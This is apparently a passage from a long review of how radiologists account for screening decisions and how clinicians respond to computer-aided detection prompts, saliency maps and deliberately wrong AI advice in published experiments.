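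The explanations tended to follow the same steps. *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2023) gives a simplified example. The speaker points to a "blob" and says that its hazy shape might make it a ground-glass opacity, the technical name for such a haze. Such an opacity suggests an infection, probably COVID-19 given the pandemic, and the speaker would order a follow-up scan. The listener can object at any step, for example by agreeing that there is a haze but doubting the infection.

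Hedges such as "might be" also appeared at every step, and their position shows which claim the radiologist doubts. She may doubt whether the haze is real or only a fault in the image, or she may be sure it is real but unsure which disease caused it. The first doubt might call for another X-ray and the second for a different test. A program that prints "COVID-19, 90 per cent" does not distinguish between them. The screening reader's "I think" is more informative because it appears next to "BT", so it applies to the claim that the patch is normal tissue.

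Participants in this experiment designed their explanations for an imagined student. Kaufman and Kirsh kept the explanations one-way so that they would be comparable with those of AI systems, which at the time did not allow a conversation. The results are good evidence that radiologists adjust what they say to the recipient, but the explanations contain no repair, and the researchers did not test whether a real student would have understood the longer version better.

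### Reports that leave the department

Newer fieldwork covers reports written for a recipient who is elsewhere and is not a radiologist. In *It Works Better When I Do That*, Clark, Owen and colleagues (2023) observed five radiologists and six reporting radiographers for 35 hours in three hospitals, mostly in the participants' own offices. The participants worked in fields such as chest, bone and children's imaging, and dictated reports to speech recognition software while they looked at the images. In *Investigations Of Device Use In Radiology Departments*, Clark (2025) describes how a clinician asks for a scan and gives a reason, a radiologist decides whether the scan is justified, and the report answers the clinician's question and adds anything else important.

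The software has not made the reports uniform. When Clark and colleagues asked how people wrote them, only one of the eleven listed a definite structure. Others said they had a formula in their heads or found their method hard to describe. One admitted skipping to the conclusion of other people's reports. As in the older research, readers depend on knowing how their colleagues write. This matters more here because a surgeon who receives a report in an unfamiliar style cannot rely on her own reading of the scan as easily as a second screening reader can.

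In one session the software repeatedly typed "in changed" when the radiologist had said "unchanged", the modern equivalent of "NRC". A tired proofreader who deleted the wrong letters could turn a reassuring report into an alarming one. Interruptions forced another participant to stop work more than twenty times in a session. The workload is also large. According to Clark, NHS England carried out 48.5 million imaging tests in the year to October 2024.

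This kind of account has become slow to repair. One radiologist found something that needed action and tried to telephone the doctor who had requested the scan. The radiologist spent over ten minutes waiting about five minutes for the switchboard, which could not connect the call, then searching for the doctor's details online and leaving a voicemail. Rank also affected how staff contacted each other. In one of the two health boards, they telephoned or emailed senior colleagues but sent instant messages to their equals.

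Clark and colleagues recommend a common reporting framework. Standard headings would help a surgeon find the conclusion, and agreed channels might have saved those ten minutes. Neither would help as much with the wording under the headings, which still has to suit the case and the person who asked.

### Habit, seniority and thin records

Colleagues can understand one another's screening notes, and the notes fit the case, so the notes easily meet the first two conditions for a good account. They are less certain to meet the other three.

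Procter and colleagues argue that double reading makes accounts open to repair, because a second reader can question the first and negotiate. But five of Hartswood's six centres had rules that made negotiation unnecessary. Four recalled a woman if either reader wanted to, and the fifth sent disagreements to a third reader. Only the sixth settled disagreements by discussion. One of the others had tried discussion but gave it up because each reader held out for the kinds of feature they were good at spotting. Readers elsewhere feared that a dominant personality would win the discussion.

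A senior reader could overrule a trainee without giving an account, even where the rules provided for discussion. The centre that discussed disagreements used double reading mainly for training. There, a trainee marked a case for recall but added that it was "probably OK". An experienced reader looked at the films and scribbled out the request without any discussion, and the woman went back to routine screening. The senior reader may well have been right, as the trainee's own comment suggested. But the trainee got no explanation that would help with similar cases, and a note that says only "Benign" gives none either.

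The readers' accounts have stronger backing, since the form shows who decided what and others can reopen the case. The readers work under a director, who has overall accountability for the local service according to the British government's *breast screening best practice guidance on leading a breast screening service*. Still, two readers can rely on each other. One reader told Hartswood that double reading "can take away some pressure".

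Radiologists' stated reasons do not always include everything that influenced their decisions. Readers who had passed a long run of normal films began to worry about what they had missed, and one said that she might then recall every other woman in the next batch. Another, unsure about a lymph node that would be hard to investigate further, said that this difficulty "shouldn't affect judgement" but did. A reader may describe the lymph node accurately on a form without recording such influences. Human accounts can therefore also be plausible without fully reflecting how the decision was made.

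*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women from 43 English centres to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with second readers who could not. When the first reader had chosen recall, the second was more likely to choose it too if the decision was visible. Hiding the decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8 per cent, with no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Of the women recalled, 22.1 per cent had cancer when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, and 20.6 per cent when the second reader could. Agreement between two readers is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if one has seen the other's decision.

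One of Hartswood's readers had expected the opposite, that hiding the first decision would increase recalls, believing that second readers suppressed their own suspicions when a colleague had seen nothing wrong. The two effects can both be true because the rules for recall differed. In that reader's centre, one vote was enough for recall, so a second reader who copied a recall changed nothing, while one who copied a "no recall" removed the only vote for it. In the English data, a third person decided every disagreement, so a second reader who copied a recall sent the woman to further tests without arbitration. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites earlier research in which blinded readers recalled more women, and notes that European guidelines make no recommendation either way.

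A colleague's account is thus both useful and a source of bias, and readers had found their own ways of managing this long before the large study. Some tried not to look at the first reader's entry. Others went through several sets of films before turning to the forms, so that they had formed their own opinions before reading a colleague's.

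## Computer prompts without reasons

A computer prompt is a mark that a program places on an image to draw the reader's attention. In the early 2000s, British researchers tested one such program, R2 ImageChecker, which American regulators had approved in 1998. It analysed a scanned mammogram and printed a copy with marks on areas that might contain cancer, but gave no reasons for the marks. This technology, computer-aided detection (CAD), predates the AI systems that now read mammograms. Researchers studied it unusually closely, with a controlled trial, experiments on its errors, and fieldwork among the readers who used it.

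The designers of such tools wanted to prevent oversights, in which a reader misses a cancer because her eyes never reach it or pass over it too quickly. Prompts were not meant to help a reader who looks carefully at a cancer and takes it for something harmless. In *Computer-Aided Mammography*, Hartswood and Procter (1999) explain that radiologists were not supposed to attach any clinical significance to a prompt or its absence. On this view, a prompt needs no reason, because the reader only has to look. But Hartswood and Procter, who were helping to develop a similar tool in Edinburgh, also recognised that a program that marked every bright patch would be useless. It has to leave most patches unmarked, so each mark reflects some kind of judgement about what looks suspicious.

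### The ImageChecker trial

*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports a trial that ran at five English screening centres between January 2001 and July 2002. The trial recruited 50 readers, of whom 30 were radiologists, 15 were radiographers and five were breast clinicians. It used the films of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer. Screening had found 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are found between screening visits, and a panel of radiologists had judged that the original readers missed them.

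Every reader went through all 180 cases twice, once with prompts and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. In training, the researchers told readers how often to expect prompts and showed them cases that the tool often marked wrongly. They also told readers to look at the films as usual before turning to the marked copy.

On average the prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity, the proportion of cancers that readers recalled, or to specificity, the proportion of healthy women they did not recall. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second study whose design favoured the tool. They used 44 cancers that an earlier reader had missed, and gave preference to cancers that the tool had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78 to 81 per cent, just short of statistical significance. Their economic analysis found that prompting would increase costs.

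### Where the benefit went

An average effect of zero can mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped in some cases and did harm in others. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, re-examined the trial data to find out which.

Without prompts, the 50 readers made 2,994 decisions about the 60 cancers (six data points were missing). In 741 of these decisions, they failed to recall the woman. The tool correctly marked the cancer in 314 of the 741. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and still found everything they found without help, they would have made 314 fewer errors, and sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points (314/2,994).

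What happened was very different:

| Failures to recall a woman with cancer | Without prompts | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The tool had marked the cancer | 314 | 279 |
| The tool had not marked the cancer | 427 | 445 |
| All cancers | 741 | 724 |

(Alberdi and colleagues' own table of counts has the two conditions the wrong way round for cancers, as their text and error rates show.)

Readers made 35 fewer errors where the tool had marked the cancer and 18 more where it had not. The net gain was 17 correct decisions, or about 0.6 points out of a possible 10.5. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, so the table alone does not prove that the prompts had opposite effects.

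Better evidence comes from readers who made different decisions about the same cancer on the two occasions. Experts often disagree with themselves, so some of these changes had nothing to do with the tool. But if chance were the only cause, changes for the worse and for the better should roughly balance, however difficult the cancer. When the tool had failed to mark the cancer, 89 decisions were worse with prompts and 73 were better, which gives odds of 1.22. When it had marked the cancer, 113 were worse and 147 better, which gives odds of 0.77. (Alberdi and colleagues print 0.73, apparently a slip.) The ratio of these odds is about 1.59, in line with the 1.58 from their statistical test (p = 0.027). So when a reader changed her decision, the odds that the change was for the worse were about 60 per cent higher if the tool had missed the cancer. This evidence is moderate, and the test treats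 every decision as independent although the same 50 people judged the same 60 cancers.

The effect was clearer for healthy women. When the tool left a healthy woman's films blank, readers wrongly recalled her in 9.7 per cent of decisions, compared with 15.5 per cent without the tool. But the counts imply that it put at least one false prompt on the films of about 99 of the 120 healthy women. For these women, wrong recalls rose slightly, from 18.9 to 20.0 per cent.

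Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, then looked at individual spots on the image. Readers in the trial had marked suspicious features on paper, so the researchers could compare these marks with the prompts and with the true position of each cancer. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. They found that readers did respond to the prompts. A prompt on a cancer raised the chance that a reader would call that spot suspicious by about 3 percentage points, and a prompt on a harmless spot raised it by about 5. Where a cancer had no correct prompt, the chance fell by almost 4 points.

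The same analysis found that about 13.5 per cent of the recalls of women with these cancers were for the wrong spot. The trial used the usual scoring and counted them as successes because the women did have cancer, but a reader who had to explain one of these recalls to a colleague would have pointed at a harmless patch. There were 196 such recalls both with and without prompts, so the tool did not cause these errors. The researchers caution that a different criterion for identifying the right spot could have changed the figure.

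### When the tool misses the cancer

The trial contained too few cancers that the tool had missed to show how readers respond to such failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on the other nine.

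Twenty readers from the original trial read this set with prompts and recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers. That was surprisingly low, but the cancers may have been hard to see, so the researchers gave the same films without prompts to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 per cent. Six of the more experienced readers in this group then looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were. Based on their answers, the researchers set aside six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Of the remaining 24, readers with prompts recalled 61 per cent and readers without prompts recalled 73 per cent.

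| Cancers recalled | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (9) | 55% | 67% |
| Not marked at all (5) | 33% | 54% |
| All 24 | 61% | 73% |

The gap is widest for the films that the tool left blank, which suggests that readers took a blank copy as a sign that the woman was healthy. However, that row covers only five cancers, and different people read the films with and without prompts. The researchers could not assign readers at random because they only thought of the second group after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without.

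The top row of the table is also a reason for caution, because readers with prompts did worse even on cancers that the tool had marked correctly, where the prompt should not have reassured them. They also recalled fewer healthy women, 10 per cent compared with 14. Either difference could be due to chance, but together they raise the possibility that this group was more reluctant to recall anyone. That could explain part of the 12-point gap, but it less easily explains why the gap was 21 points for the blank films and 9 for the correctly marked ones.

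Even if prompts caused the whole difference, that difference would not be an estimate of the harm in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately included cancers that the tool missed. The tool marked only a third of the cancers in this set, compared with about three-quarters in the original trial.

### What readers thought a prompt meant

Fieldwork during the trial and in everyday screening helps explain these numbers. Observers spent about a month in total with readers using the tool. They filmed the sessions, asked readers to think aloud, and later reviewed the difficult cases with them. Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 paper reports that readers cared a great deal about what a prompt "meant", that is, how the features of the mammogram could explain it.

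Readers sometimes gave up and said they did not know why the tool had marked a spot, but they often found a reason. A reader might decide that the tool had marked a composite shadow of overlapping tissue. She would then say what she thought had triggered the mark and explain that the feature was harmless because she could distinguish the overlapping tissues.

Hartswood, Procter and colleagues (2003) drew on this fieldwork in *‘Repairing’ the Machine*. The title refers to how readers made up for what the tool did not provide. ImageChecker could not rephrase a strange prompt as a colleague would, so readers worked out for themselves how it might make sense and carried on. Procter and colleagues later described the problem with a prompt as assertion without explanation. The tool in effect marked a place as suspicious and left the reader to work out why.

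*Suspicious Minds*, by Slack, Procter and colleagues, describes the work and knowledge that radiologists usually rely on when they suspect something on a film. For example, they take a film of a dense breast to a separate light box, or cover part of one film with another so that they can concentrate on the rest. They also know that the same object is more suspicious in some parts of the breast than in others. A computer prompt shows none of this work, so the reader has to start from the mark and look for what might be suspicious there.

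Readers who found reasons for the prompts were doing something similar to Garfinkel's students, who found reasons in random answers. But ImageChecker's prompts depended on the image, so a reader who thought the tool had mistaken overlapping tissue for a mass could have been right. The fieldwork did not test whether such guesses matched what the program had computed.

A wrong guess about why the program marked a spot does little harm if the reader dismisses the prompt. If a colleague asks why she did not recall the woman, she can say that the shadow separates on the other view, and the colleague can check this without knowing why the program marked it. A decision that relies on the prompt is harder to account for. One reader, looking at a dense breast, said that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go" but that she would probably recall the woman after seeing the prompt. She added that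 the feature did not look like a mass. If a surgeon asked why she had recalled the woman, she could say that the breast was hard to read and that the computer had marked it, but she could not say what was wrong with the marked spot. The prompt changed her decision without giving her anything to put in her own account, so it fails the fifth condition for a good account.

Observers also saw readers use the absence of a prompt as evidence for "no recall". The designers had not intended this, but the inference had some basis. In each of the trial's three sets, the tool left the films of six to eleven healthy women blank, but those of only one or two women with cancer. Since most films had prompts and most prompts were false, a blank copy was more informative than a marked one. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may be psychologically unable to disregard a missing prompt, and that asking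 them to may also be a mistake, since it does carry information. The danger is that its value depends on how often the tool misses cancers. In the follow-up set, nine of the 27 blank copies belonged to women with cancer.

### System biography

With experience, readers came to believe they knew which features the tool would mark and which it would not. Alberdi and colleagues call this a "biography" of the tool. Readers often said they had expected a particular prompt, and some then dismissed it because they had already judged the feature harmless. They still paid attention to prompts, but interpreted each one based on what they had seen the tool do before.

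Knowing the tool's biography partly made up for the missing explanation. A reader who has seen the tool mark calcified arteries many times does not need to puzzle over another such mark. We rely on similar knowledge of our colleagues, such as knowing that one of them worries too much about lymph nodes. According to Slack and colleagues, readers' trust in a tool depends partly on whether they can make sense of its behaviour.

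A biography can also be wrong, and the reader may have no way of noticing. Readers can easily feel that they expected a prompt once they have seen it, and the fieldworkers did not measure how well readers could predict prompts in advance. The follow-up experiment suggests how slowly readers might notice a change. Its 20 readers had got to know the tool during the trial, and the researchers did not warn them that it would miss many more cancers this time. Only ten returned the questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

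In ordinary screening, readers learn about false prompts much faster than about missed cancers. Hartswood and Procter put the rate at about three to six cancers per thousand women screened. If the tool failed to mark a quarter of them, as it did in the trial, it would miss one cancer for roughly every 600 to 1,200 women screened. A reader would learn of the miss only if she or her colleague spotted the cancer, or if somebody told her about it later. Over the same period, she would see false prompts on hundreds of healthy women.

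### Missing reasons or too many prompts

The trial did not persuade the British programme to adopt the tool. Procter and colleagues infer that the missing accounts were part of the reason, because readers could use the tool well only if they could explain what it did, and it gave them no help with this. The observations partly support this inference, because readers struggled to explain the prompts and used them in ways the designers had not intended.

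Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, put more weight on the tool's performance. They suggest that it may have brought no benefit because it had low specificity and poor sensitivity for subtle cancers, and because its prompts could not help readers make decisions. One earlier evaluation found an average of 2.06 prompts per case. According to Hartswood and Procter, readers typically went through 50 to 150 mammograms in a session. A session of 100 would therefore have produced about 200 prompts but contained, on average, less than one cancer. Almost all the prompts would have been false, and readers complained that there were too many and that they were distracting.

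The tool also tended to fail on the same cancers as the readers, so it helped least with the cases they found hardest. No explanation could have solved this problem. Without prompts, readers failed to recall 14 per cent of the cancers that the tool could mark and 57 per cent of those that it could not.

The American experience also counts against the idea that tools fail because they give no reasons. *Computer aided detection not associated with improved accuracy in digital screening mammography*, from 2 Minute Medicine, reports that 74 per cent of screening mammograms in the United States involved CAD by 2008. Regulators had approved the technology and the public insurance programme paid for it. It spread quickly, although the study behind that report found no gain in accuracy. Yeager, writing in *Radiology Today*, describes an American study of 1.6 million film mammograms in which CAD lowered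 specificity without improving detection. So American clinics adopted prompts that gave no reasons and had no clear benefit, presumably in part because insurance covered them.

In Britain, later studies were more favourable to CAD than the ImageChecker trial. Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008) describes a study of old mammograms in which one doctor with a CAD system found as many cancers as two doctors. The researchers worried that doctors might recall more women when no real patient was waiting for the result, so they repeated the comparison in live screening with more than 28,000 women from Nottingham, Manchester and Coventry. One reader with CAD again found about as many cancers as two readers. Prompts without reasons can therefore be useful, at least as a substitute for a second reader's check. They do not replace the second reader's note, but a screening programme may decide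 that it does not need one.

Reasons might still have made the false prompts less of a burden. A reader who knew that the tool had reacted to a calcified artery could have dismissed the mark in a second. But 200 explanations in a session would have taken a long time to read, and a convincing explanation of a false prompt might have led to more unnecessary recalls. The trial cannot settle this because no group of readers saw the same prompts with reasons. On the present evidence, the tool's errors explain its poor results better than the missing reasons do, though the missing reasons help more in explaining why readers treated prompts, and blank films, as evidence about whether a woman had cancer.

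### A searchable record of past cases

Procter and colleagues propose that readers share the biography through a searchable record of the tool's past cases, instead of each relying on memory. A reader puzzled by a prompt on a faint patch near the chest wall could look up earlier prompts on similar patches and see how many turned out to be cancer. She could also look up cancers that the tool had failed to mark, and learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take her years.

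This would give her something to use in her own account. "The tool often marks this kind of shadow, and it has almost always been harmless" is a reason a colleague can check, and it is better than "I ignored the computer". It would also let new readers start with their colleagues' experience of the tool. But it would still only describe what the tool usually marks and how those marks have turned out. The colleague would also want to know what this patch looks like, since it may be an exception.

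The record could not show why the program had marked this patch. Two patches that look alike to a radiologist may have triggered the program for different reasons, so she would have to decide which past cases were similar enough to be relevant. The record also would not provide backing, the fourth condition for a good account, because a list of past results faces no consequences if the next prompt is wrong. Somebody would have to take responsibility for keeping the record accurate.

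Keeping the record accurate would be hard. Women in the British programme went three years between screening visits, so the record might list a blank film as a success long before anyone discovered the cancer. A software update would also leave the record describing a tool that readers no longer had. ImageChecker's manufacturer developed at least two new versions of its algorithms after the trial began, and the researchers had to make sure that their follow-up used the old one.

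Old cases may also be hard to understand outside the clinic that produced them. *Problems of data mobility and reuse in the provision of computer-based training* (Hartswood, Procter and colleagues, 2012) describes difficulties in building training tools for radiologists from archived screening images and case notes. Screening notes are brief, so a useful record would need to include the earlier films, the readers' reasons and the eventual outcome as well as the prompt.

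Procter and colleagues leave the record for future work. The nearest precedent in their paper is a search system that Carrie Cai and colleagues built for pathologists. It finds earlier microscope images of tissue that resemble a new one, and the pathologist can adjust what counts as a resemblance. The results only show other patients' tissue, whereas the proposed record would also include what the AI tool did with each case and whether it was right.

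Alberdi and colleagues had suggested a simpler way to correct readers' ideas about a tool, by occasionally slipping made-up cases with wrong prompts into the normal workload, just often enough to remind readers of the mistakes it can make. Readers would then see cancers the tool had missed more often than they would by chance, and would find out straight away whether they had been relying on the absence of prompts. The researchers suggested first checking whether the people who had to work with such measures would accept them.

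## Experiments with explained AI advice

The ImageChecker trial left open whether reasons would have made the prompts more useful. Later researchers have tested explanations more directly. They show clinicians an image with advice from an AI tool, add an explanation for some clinicians, and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Clinicians usually do better with good advice than with bad. The explanations have made far less difference than the advice, and there is little evidence that they help clinicians reject wrong advice.

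### How a saliency map is made

Most of these experiments used a saliency map or something that looks like one. A common way to make one is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer contains many feature maps, and each map is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a particular pattern appears in each part of the image. The network learns these patterns during training, so they have no labels. In the last such layer of two well-known networks, the grid is only 14 by 14.

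The first step is to work out how much each feature map matters for one output, such as "cancer". The software calculates how much the cancer score would change if the number in each square rose slightly, and averages the results:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the cancer score, A_k(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of squares. The weight α_k is positive if more of the pattern would tend to raise the score and negative if it would tend to lower it. The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together square by square, and replaces any negative total with zero:

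L(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

For example, suppose there are two feature maps and a grid of four squares. The four changes for map 1 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, which average 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.2, which average −0.2.

| Square | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Upper right | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
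| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The software stretches this grid to the size of the image and colours it in. The upper left is bright, and the rest is almost blank.

A radiologist can now see that something in the upper left raised the score, but not what it was. Map 1 might respond to lines that converge on a centre, which would be a good reason to suspect cancer, or to the edge of a printed label. The arithmetic and the colours would be the same in both cases. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, some models for detecting a collapsed lung made this kind of mistake by relying on the chest drains that doctors use to treat it. If the drain runs through the diseased lung, the map may highlight a plausible area even though the model is relying on the drain.

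The blank square in the lower right is also misleading. The pattern in map 2 was strongest there and lowered the cancer score, but the last step of the calculation removed it. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other categories, and because maps that kept them were worse at locating objects. This helps to find the cat in a photograph that also contains a dog, but in screening the reasons against cancer are often the main part of the account. "The lines go straight through it" is a reason not to recall a woman, and a Grad-CAM map for cancer can't show it.

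The grid is also coarse. If the image is 24 centimetres high, each of 14 rows covers about 1.7 centimetres, so the map cannot pick out single specks of calcium.

Saliency maps can be unreliable even about location. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who progressively replaced a model's learned numbers with random ones. Several saliency methods kept producing similar maps, which suggests that those maps depended largely on edges and textures in the image and very little on what the model had learned. In a test on mammograms, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion only 41 per cent of the time. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* covers another evaluation that found such maps inadequate. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that their overlap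 with the true findings was on average 24 per cent worse than a human benchmark, and that Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or complicated shapes.

A saliency map can score poorly for location and still be a good explanation. If the model relied on something outside the lesion, a faithful map should show that, and the radiologist would then have reason to doubt the output. This possibility is much of the reason for hope about saliency maps.

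### Similar cases and clinical concepts

An overlay shows a location, but a colleague asking about a recall usually wants to know what the reader saw there. Concept explanations come closer to answering that because they use radiologists' vocabulary. For example, to test whether spiky margins raise a model's cancer score, researchers collect images with spiky margins and images with smooth ones, and record the model's internal numbers for each. They then find the direction in which the numbers for the spiky images differ from those for the smooth ones. Finally, they count how many cases in a set get a higher cancer score when they shift the numbers slightly in that direction.

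The result might be that spikiness raised the score in 80 of 100 cancers. A radiologist can repeat that to a surgeon, and it is reassuring that the tool responds to something she would also look for. But the result describes the tool's general behaviour and does not show that spikiness mattered in the case in front of her. Someone also has to think of a concept before it can be tested, so a test for spiky margins will not reveal that the model has been responding to printed labels.

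Explanations that show similar cases are more specific. The tool might show an earlier image, or a typical example it learned in training, and the radiologist can compare it with the new one. "It looks like these, and they were cancers" is a reason she could give a colleague. However, she has to decide which resemblances matter, as she would with a searchable record of past cases, since two mammograms may be alike in density, in the shape of a mass, or only in the make of machine that took them.

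The review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* found that clinicians were more interested in explanations of individual outputs than in how a model works overall. They wanted to know which features mattered, how certain the output was, and what similar cases looked like.

### When the advice was wrong

Wrong AI advice can badly mislead radiologists even when it comes without an explanation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, and 12 of the 40 cases came with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

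In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations would protect radiologists from being misled by wrong AI ratings. The 92 radiologists, from Iran and Europe, each rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, using a standard scale of suspicion. The AI's rating was correct for 22 of the 30 breasts and wrong for eight. One group saw only the rating. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open the heatmap and a bar chart showing how much features such as shape, margin and age had supposedly contributed to the rating. Four more groups had all the explanations but differed in whether they first watched a video about the strengths or weaknesses of AI.

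The three levels of explanation made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors. Across all the groups, accuracy was 78 per cent for the 22 breasts on which the AI was right and 28 per cent for the eight on which it was wrong. The radiologists scored 64 per cent overall, less than the 73 per cent they would have scored by accepting every AI rating.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. If the seven groups were about the same size, each level of explanation had only about 13 people, and the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The bar chart was barely tested, because participants who had it looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent of cases. The heatmap was popular, but the most common sequence was to open it before the AI's rating, so participants who did this saw an explanation before they knew what it was supposed to explain.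 These participants seem to have used it much as earlier readers used a prompt, to find out where to look.

A larger experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each looked at eight cases and then received advice from a fictitious tool, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical image of the diagnosis next to the patient's own. The researchers called the boxes local explanations and the typical images global ones, because comparing the typical image with the patient's was meant to show how the tool worked in general.

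When the advice was correct, physicians who saw boxes were right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw typical images. When the advice was wrong, both groups did very badly, and the difference between them was not significant. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment shows which kind was better but not whether either was better than none.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues did include such a group. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who are not imaging specialists. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed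 two patients without AI, then three with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

| Experiment and explanation | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, all groups | 78% | 28% |
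| Chest X-rays, boxes | 93% | 24% |
| Chest X-rays, typical images | 85% | 26% |
| University of Michigan, no explanation | 76% | 62% |
| University of Michigan, heatmap | 77% | 64% |

(In the Michigan rows, good advice came from the standard model and bad advice from a biased one. Accuracy without AI was 73 per cent.)

The Michigan experiment is the fairest test of whether a saliency map can expose a bad model, because the biased models' heatmaps showed what was wrong. In one example, the patient did not have pneumonia and the map highlighted bones outside the lungs, apparently because low bone density is a sign of age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Biased advice lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the heatmaps recovered about 2 of them. The experiment did not find a useful benefit, but it does not rule one out, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between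 a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 7.

Bad advice does not always do so much damage. For a study of brain aneurysms, researchers built a sham tool that found almost none. After seeing its suggestions, radiologists changed only 44 of the 823 correct positive findings they had made without help. Perhaps this is because a radiologist who has already found an aneurysm can point to it, and a tool that marks nothing there gives her no rival explanation to consider. A physician with a cloudy X-ray and a confident suggestion of pneumonia has less basis for rejecting the advice.

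### From a strange heatmap to a better diagnosis

To reject the biased advice in the Michigan example, a clinician would have had to notice that the heatmap's colours lay outside the lungs, know that the colours showed what the prediction was based on, and realise that bones are a poor basis for diagnosing pneumonia. Even then, she would have learned only that the advice was unreliable. It could still have been right, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia. The heatmap did not help her work out what was wrong with the patient.

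If a colleague diagnosed pneumonia and pointed to a collarbone, the clinician could ask her what she meant. None of the explanations in these experiments allowed this kind of repair. A participant could enlarge the image or reopen the heatmap, but the heatmap would not change.

Participants thought that a machine had produced the explanations, but they came from people. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps for Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, who told participants that the AI was real. In the chest X-ray experiment, expert radiologists produced the boxes and chose the typical images. Garfinkel's students made the opposite mistake, thinking that a person had reasoned about their problems when nobody had.

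Knowing that a person was responsible for the advice might not have made recipients more careful. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label. So backing, the fourth condition for a good account, may matter more for what happens after a mistake than for whether the recipient notices it.

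Experts made the explanations used in these experiments, and they tend to mark places that other experts find sensible. The experiments therefore show how clinicians respond to neat and plausible explanations, but not how they would respond to the maps a real tool produces, which may be vague or in the wrong place.

### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected. The experiments show plenty of it, but only a comparison with the same bad advice given without an explanation can show whether explanations increase it. In the Michigan experiment, clinicians did slightly better with the explanation than without it, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

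The best evidence for concern comes from the chest X-ray experiment, where physicians who saw boxes agreed with the tool more quickly. They spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with 23 for those who saw typical images. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they called simple trust, roughly "reliance without verification". Boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong.

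But physicians can also agree quickly because the advice is quick to check. For a patient with a broken rib, 64 per cent of physicians who received correct advice with a box marking the rib made the diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those who received it with a typical image of another patient's broken rib. The typical image is little help in finding this patient's break. With the box, the physician can look at the right rib, see the break and describe it to anyone who asks. The box then partly serves as an account, even though it contains no reason.

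This cannot explain why physicians also agreed quickly with wrong advice, since the box then contained no such finding. The researchers' worry is therefore reasonable. Still, the quicker agreement did not clearly increase mistakes, perhaps because each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice.

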